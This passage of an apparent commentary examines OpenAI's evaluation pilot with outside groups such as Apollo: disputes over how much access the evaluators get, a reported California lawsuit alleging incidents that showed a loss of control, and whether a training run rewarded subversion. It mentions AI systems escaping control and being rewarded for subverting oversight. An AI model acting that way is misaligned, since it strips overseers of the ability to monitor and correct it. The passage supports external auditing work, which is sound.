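OpenAI is right that nobody has agreed on a standard, and it has given the four organisations material that outside evaluators seldom see, including unreleased models. Starting with a short pilot is also sensible, because both sides can learn what goes wrong before committing to more. But the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI provides so much less access than its chief executive promised. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI could answer him by publishing a target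 date for employee-like access, or by saying openly that it no longer plans to provide it.

OpenAI may also have a legal reason for caution. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the same week as the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's lawyers might worry that a frank conversation with an evaluator would become evidence. But such allegations from a state also give the public more reason to want an independent account.

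Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of their pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said the company was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had said the pilot would include models, training records and monitoring information. EconoTimes does not specify which records OpenAI withheld, so it is hard to tell whether the company broke the agreement or interpreted it more narrowly than Apollo did.

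If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to assess whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could say little about what models did during internal use or whether OpenAI would have noticed. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not reach a definitive finding.

Apollo can publish that limitation, but OpenAI could still tell customers and regulators that outside experts had assessed its models for four months. Future agreements should bar a developer from citing an assessment as support for any claim the evaluator reports it could not assess. The developer would then have its own reason to provide the missing records.
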